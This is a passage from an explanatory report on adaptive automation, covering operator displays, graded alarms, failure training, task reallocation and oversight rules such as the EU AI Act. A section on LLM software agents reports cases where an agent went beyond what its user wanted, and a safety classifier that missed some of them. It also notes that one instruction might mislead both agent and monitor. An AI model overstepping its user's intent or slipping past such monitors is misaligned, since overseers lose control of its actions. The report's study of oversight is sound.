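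The trigger in this experiment also had the unusual advantage of calculating workload from the known state of the simulated tasks and looking five seconds ahead in the scenario, so it didn't have to interpret noisy signals from the pilot's body. Pilots who consent to a trigger like this may not be able to recognise false proposals from a real one.

### When the driver and the computer follow different cars

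A person can correct a trigger only after noticing that the computer's picture of the situation is wrong. Inagaki illustrates this with a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver is following car A when car C cuts in between them. If the computer has detected C, it slows the car. If not, it keeps regulating the distance to A and may drive into C. A driver who assumes that the computer has detected C will wait for it to brake.

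Inagaki recommends that designers list every combination of the car the computer is following and the car the driver thinks it is following. Each could be car A, car C or no car, which gives nine combinations. In six of them, the driver is wrong about what the computer is following.

| Computer follows | Driver thinks it follows | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | The driver waits for braking that never comes |
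| A | No car | The driver takes over unnecessarily |
| C | A | The car brakes and surprises the driver |
| C | No car | The driver brakes as well, harder than necessary |
| No car | A | The car speeds up in a bend, where the sensor has lost A |
| No car | C | The car speeds up towards C |

Agreement between the driver and the computer does not guarantee safety either. If C cuts in too abruptly, the car may hit it even though the driver has seen it and the computer has detected it.

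For each dangerous combination, the designer can draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the causes that could combine to produce it. In the first row, the sensor must miss C and the driver must believe that it has detected C. Suppose the sensor misses one car in 100 that cuts in, and one driver in five wrongly assumes that it has worked. If the two errors are independent, the dangerous combination occurs once in 500 such manoeuvres. A display that marks the car being followed would make the sensor's failures visible. Without any improvement to the sensor, this might reduce the drivers' mistake to one in 50, and the combination to one in 5,000.

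### What the display has to show

The cruise control display answers one question, what the computer believes. For adaptive automation, an operator needs answers to five.

| Question | Example from a workload trigger |
|---|---|
| Who is doing what? | "Radio: computer. Flight path: pilot." |
| What does the computer believe? | "Workload high." |
| Why did it act? | "Three radio calls unanswered." |
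| What will it do next? | "Radio returns to pilot in 60 seconds." |
| How sure is it? | "Low confidence: heart-rate signal poor." |

The third answer is particularly useful for catching false triggers. If a pilot can read that the automation took over the radio because three calls went unanswered, the pilot may know that those calls were meant for another aircraft. Without that explanation, the pilot has to guess the reason for the takeover.

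Without such answers, operators are likely to face automation surprises like the one at Amsterdam. Inagaki gives the example of two conditions, A and A*, that differ only slightly. If the operator thinks A has occurred but the computer has detected A*, the computer's action seems inexplicable even though it follows its rule exactly. More elaborate rules have more of these near-identical conditions, so a sophisticated trigger can be harder to supervise than a crude one.

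O'Hara and Higgins report Miller and Funk's observation that helicopter crews spent about a third of their time discussing plans, intentions and who was responsible for what. The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental assistant for US military helicopters, therefore added a small panel with four entries: the type of mission phase the computer inferred, the most important task it inferred for each of the two pilots, and its own most important task. The crew could correct any wrong entry.

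In simulator trials, eight pilots rated the panel useful and reported a lower workload with it, but they did not think they performed better. Letting the crew correct the computer's estimate of their intent is better than giving them only a veto, because a veto stops just one wrong action. If the computer still classifies the crew as attacking when they are trying to escape, it will soon propose another.

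Giving operators more information can make their work harder. In the experiment with Army aviators, the display that explained the automation's state and reasons increased workload, made pilots less efficient at handling several tasks and reduced their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and now recommend a sparse display during demanding work, with explanations available on request or in training.

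This is good evidence that a continuous explanation can take up more attention than it saves. It is weaker evidence that pilots don't need one, because the experiment did not test whether the explanation helped them recognise a false trigger. A reasonable compromise is to show continuously who has each task, announce changes briefly, and let pilots see the reasons by pressing a button. The display can also delay information that would only distract. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell in some airliners stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached decision speed.

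### Alarms that show how sure the computer is

Most alarms are either on or off, so a barely suspicious reading sounds the same as an unmistakable one. A likelihood alarm has several grades that show how likely a signal is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their subjects did a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers contained a signal, and a simulated monitoring system used colour or spoken words to indicate how likely a signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load.

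Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found a similar benefit in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. People trusted a graded alarm more than an on-off alarm, responded to it more often, and did better at both the task it supported and a second task. When people could check the alarms against the raw data, only those with the on-off alarm did worse at the second task. Presumably those with the graded alarm saved their checks for the doubtful cases.

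The same classifier can illustrate why grades help. In 1,000 time windows, it produces 45 correct triggers and 95 false ones. Suppose its strongest detections are labelled "likely" and the rest "possible", and the "likely" group contains 30 of the correct triggers and 10 of the false ones.

| Grade | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Possible | 15 | 85 | 15% |

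With the grades, the operator knows which triggers deserve a quick response, even though the classifier is no more accurate. A designer could also handle each grade differently. For example, the computer could act on a "likely" trigger unless the operator objects, but ask the operator before acting on a "possible" one.

Confidence grades are useful only if they match how often the computer is right, and some faults don't lower its confidence. At Amsterdam, the radio altimeter marked its reading of −8 feet as normal. A likelihood display that relied on that marking would have shown high confidence in a false height.

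### Practising with failures

People may check reliable automation too rarely because they never see it fail, so instructors can make it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, using a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some participants received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the computer could be wrong. The first group later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

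The result suggests that a warning in the manual is a poor substitute for experience of failures. But training with failures works best for the kinds of failure it includes. An operator who has practised with a trigger that takes tasks too early may not have learned to notice one that doesn't activate when it should. Instructors also have to keep trainees from expecting failures to be as common in service as in training. If the trigger fails once an hour in the simulator and once a year in service, trainees may at first check far too often, then stop checking when they find no failures.

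### Giving the task back for a while

Adaptive automation offers a remedy of its own, which is to return an automated task to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. The set-up was like that of the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automatic routine that monitored the engine and sometimes missed a malfunction. The experiment lasted for three sessions of 30 minutes, and the researchers divided the participants into groups:

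- One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, whatever their results so far.
- Another group took it over at the same point, but only those participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard.
- In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. When the automation resumed for another 40 minutes, both of these groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though they were no longer doing the task themselves.

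The group that got the task back on a fixed schedule improved as much as the group whose performance determined when it was returned. This is convenient for designers, because a clock is a much simpler trigger than a measurement of the operator and can fail in far fewer ways. But each return is a reallocation with its own risks. A fixed schedule can return the engine task just as the pilot begins a difficult approach, so it needs at least a rule for postponing the change.

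Ten minutes of manual monitoring gives an operator practice at recognising engine malfunctions, but not at recognising wrong reallocations. To get better at catching a faulty trigger, an operator would need to practise deciding when tasks should be reallocated, for instance by making those decisions for ten minutes and then comparing them with the computer's.

### Software agents that ask for permission

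The same design question applies to software agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. An agent that asks for approval before each step works at level 5. One that proceeds while a person watches and can interrupt is closer to a design with a veto.

Requests for approval soon become routine. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests. The company takes this as a sign of fatigue, but the percentage alone can't show that people were careless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, even a perfect reviewer would approve 990. A user who approves 930 refuses 70, which could include all of the harmful requests or none. A developer who wants to know whether approval works has to measure how many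 harmful requests people refuse, for example by including test requests whose right answer is known.

An operator who spends five seconds on each request needs almost an hour and a half for 1,000 requests, and five seconds is too short to understand a complicated command.

Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently still supervised the agent, but more by watching and stepping in than by approving each step. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they do not show whether the interruptions came in time.

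Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by using a classifier to determine which actions may go ahead without a person. The classifier is a trigger as this report uses the term, because it sets when a decision passes to somebody else. It can fail by stopping a harmless action (a false trigger) or by letting a harmful one through without approval (a missed trigger).

Anthropic reported that its own classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful in this way, the classifier stops about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. The operator would then examine about 48 actions instead of 10,000, but would not see the two harmful actions the classifier missed.

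The classifier is safer than asking every time if a tired user would have caught fewer than eight of the ten. But if the classifier and the agent use similar models, an instruction that misleads one may also mislead the other, a common-cause failure like those of identical flight computers. It therefore helps to limit the damage in ways that don't require judging each action, such as confining the agent to copies of files that the user can easily restore.

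### What the rules ask of the overseer

The EU's AI Act (2024) turns some of these design aims into legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
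- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 15 requires the machine to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. It also requires resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Together, the two articles address Inagaki's problem sensibly, because they do not let a developer use human oversight to excuse an unreliable machine.

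Both leave the hardest questions to the designer. Article 14 doesn't specify how many failures an overseer has to catch or how much time a veto must allow. If a wrong reallocation does its damage in two seconds, a stop button could meet the article's wording without giving the overseer time to prevent the harm. Awareness of over-reliance is also a modest safeguard, because Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing failures was more effective than being told about them. A declared accuracy of 90% would be correct for the overload classifier but wouldn't show that two-thirds of its triggers are false.

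These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Civil aircraft and cars largely remain under their own laws, so Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly.

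Nuclear guidance is more specific about adaptive automation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its reviewers five guidelines, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce. Each configuration should have predefined roles for people and machines, and operators should have controls for changing the automation. If the automation can change without their request, the system should warn them early enough to override the change and identify the condition that triggered it. It should then confirm that the change has happened.

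A designer who follows these guidelines answers most of the questions an operator would ask about a reallocation, although the guidelines do not mention the computer's confidence. They favour letting the operator veto a change over surprising the operator with it, but do not require approval for every change. They cover what the operator sees and can do, but not the quality of the trigger. Dickerson and colleagues summarise a later evaluation, which found the commission's guidance sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor automation and detect its failures, but insufficient for reviewing triggering conditions, the design of configurations and the operator's changing role.

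O'Hara and Higgins point out that no guideline explains how to set the threshold for a reallocation, how long an allocation should last before it may change again, or how many configurations an operator can handle without confusing them. A reviewer can therefore check that a control room announces each reallocation in time, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the computer should have proposed it.
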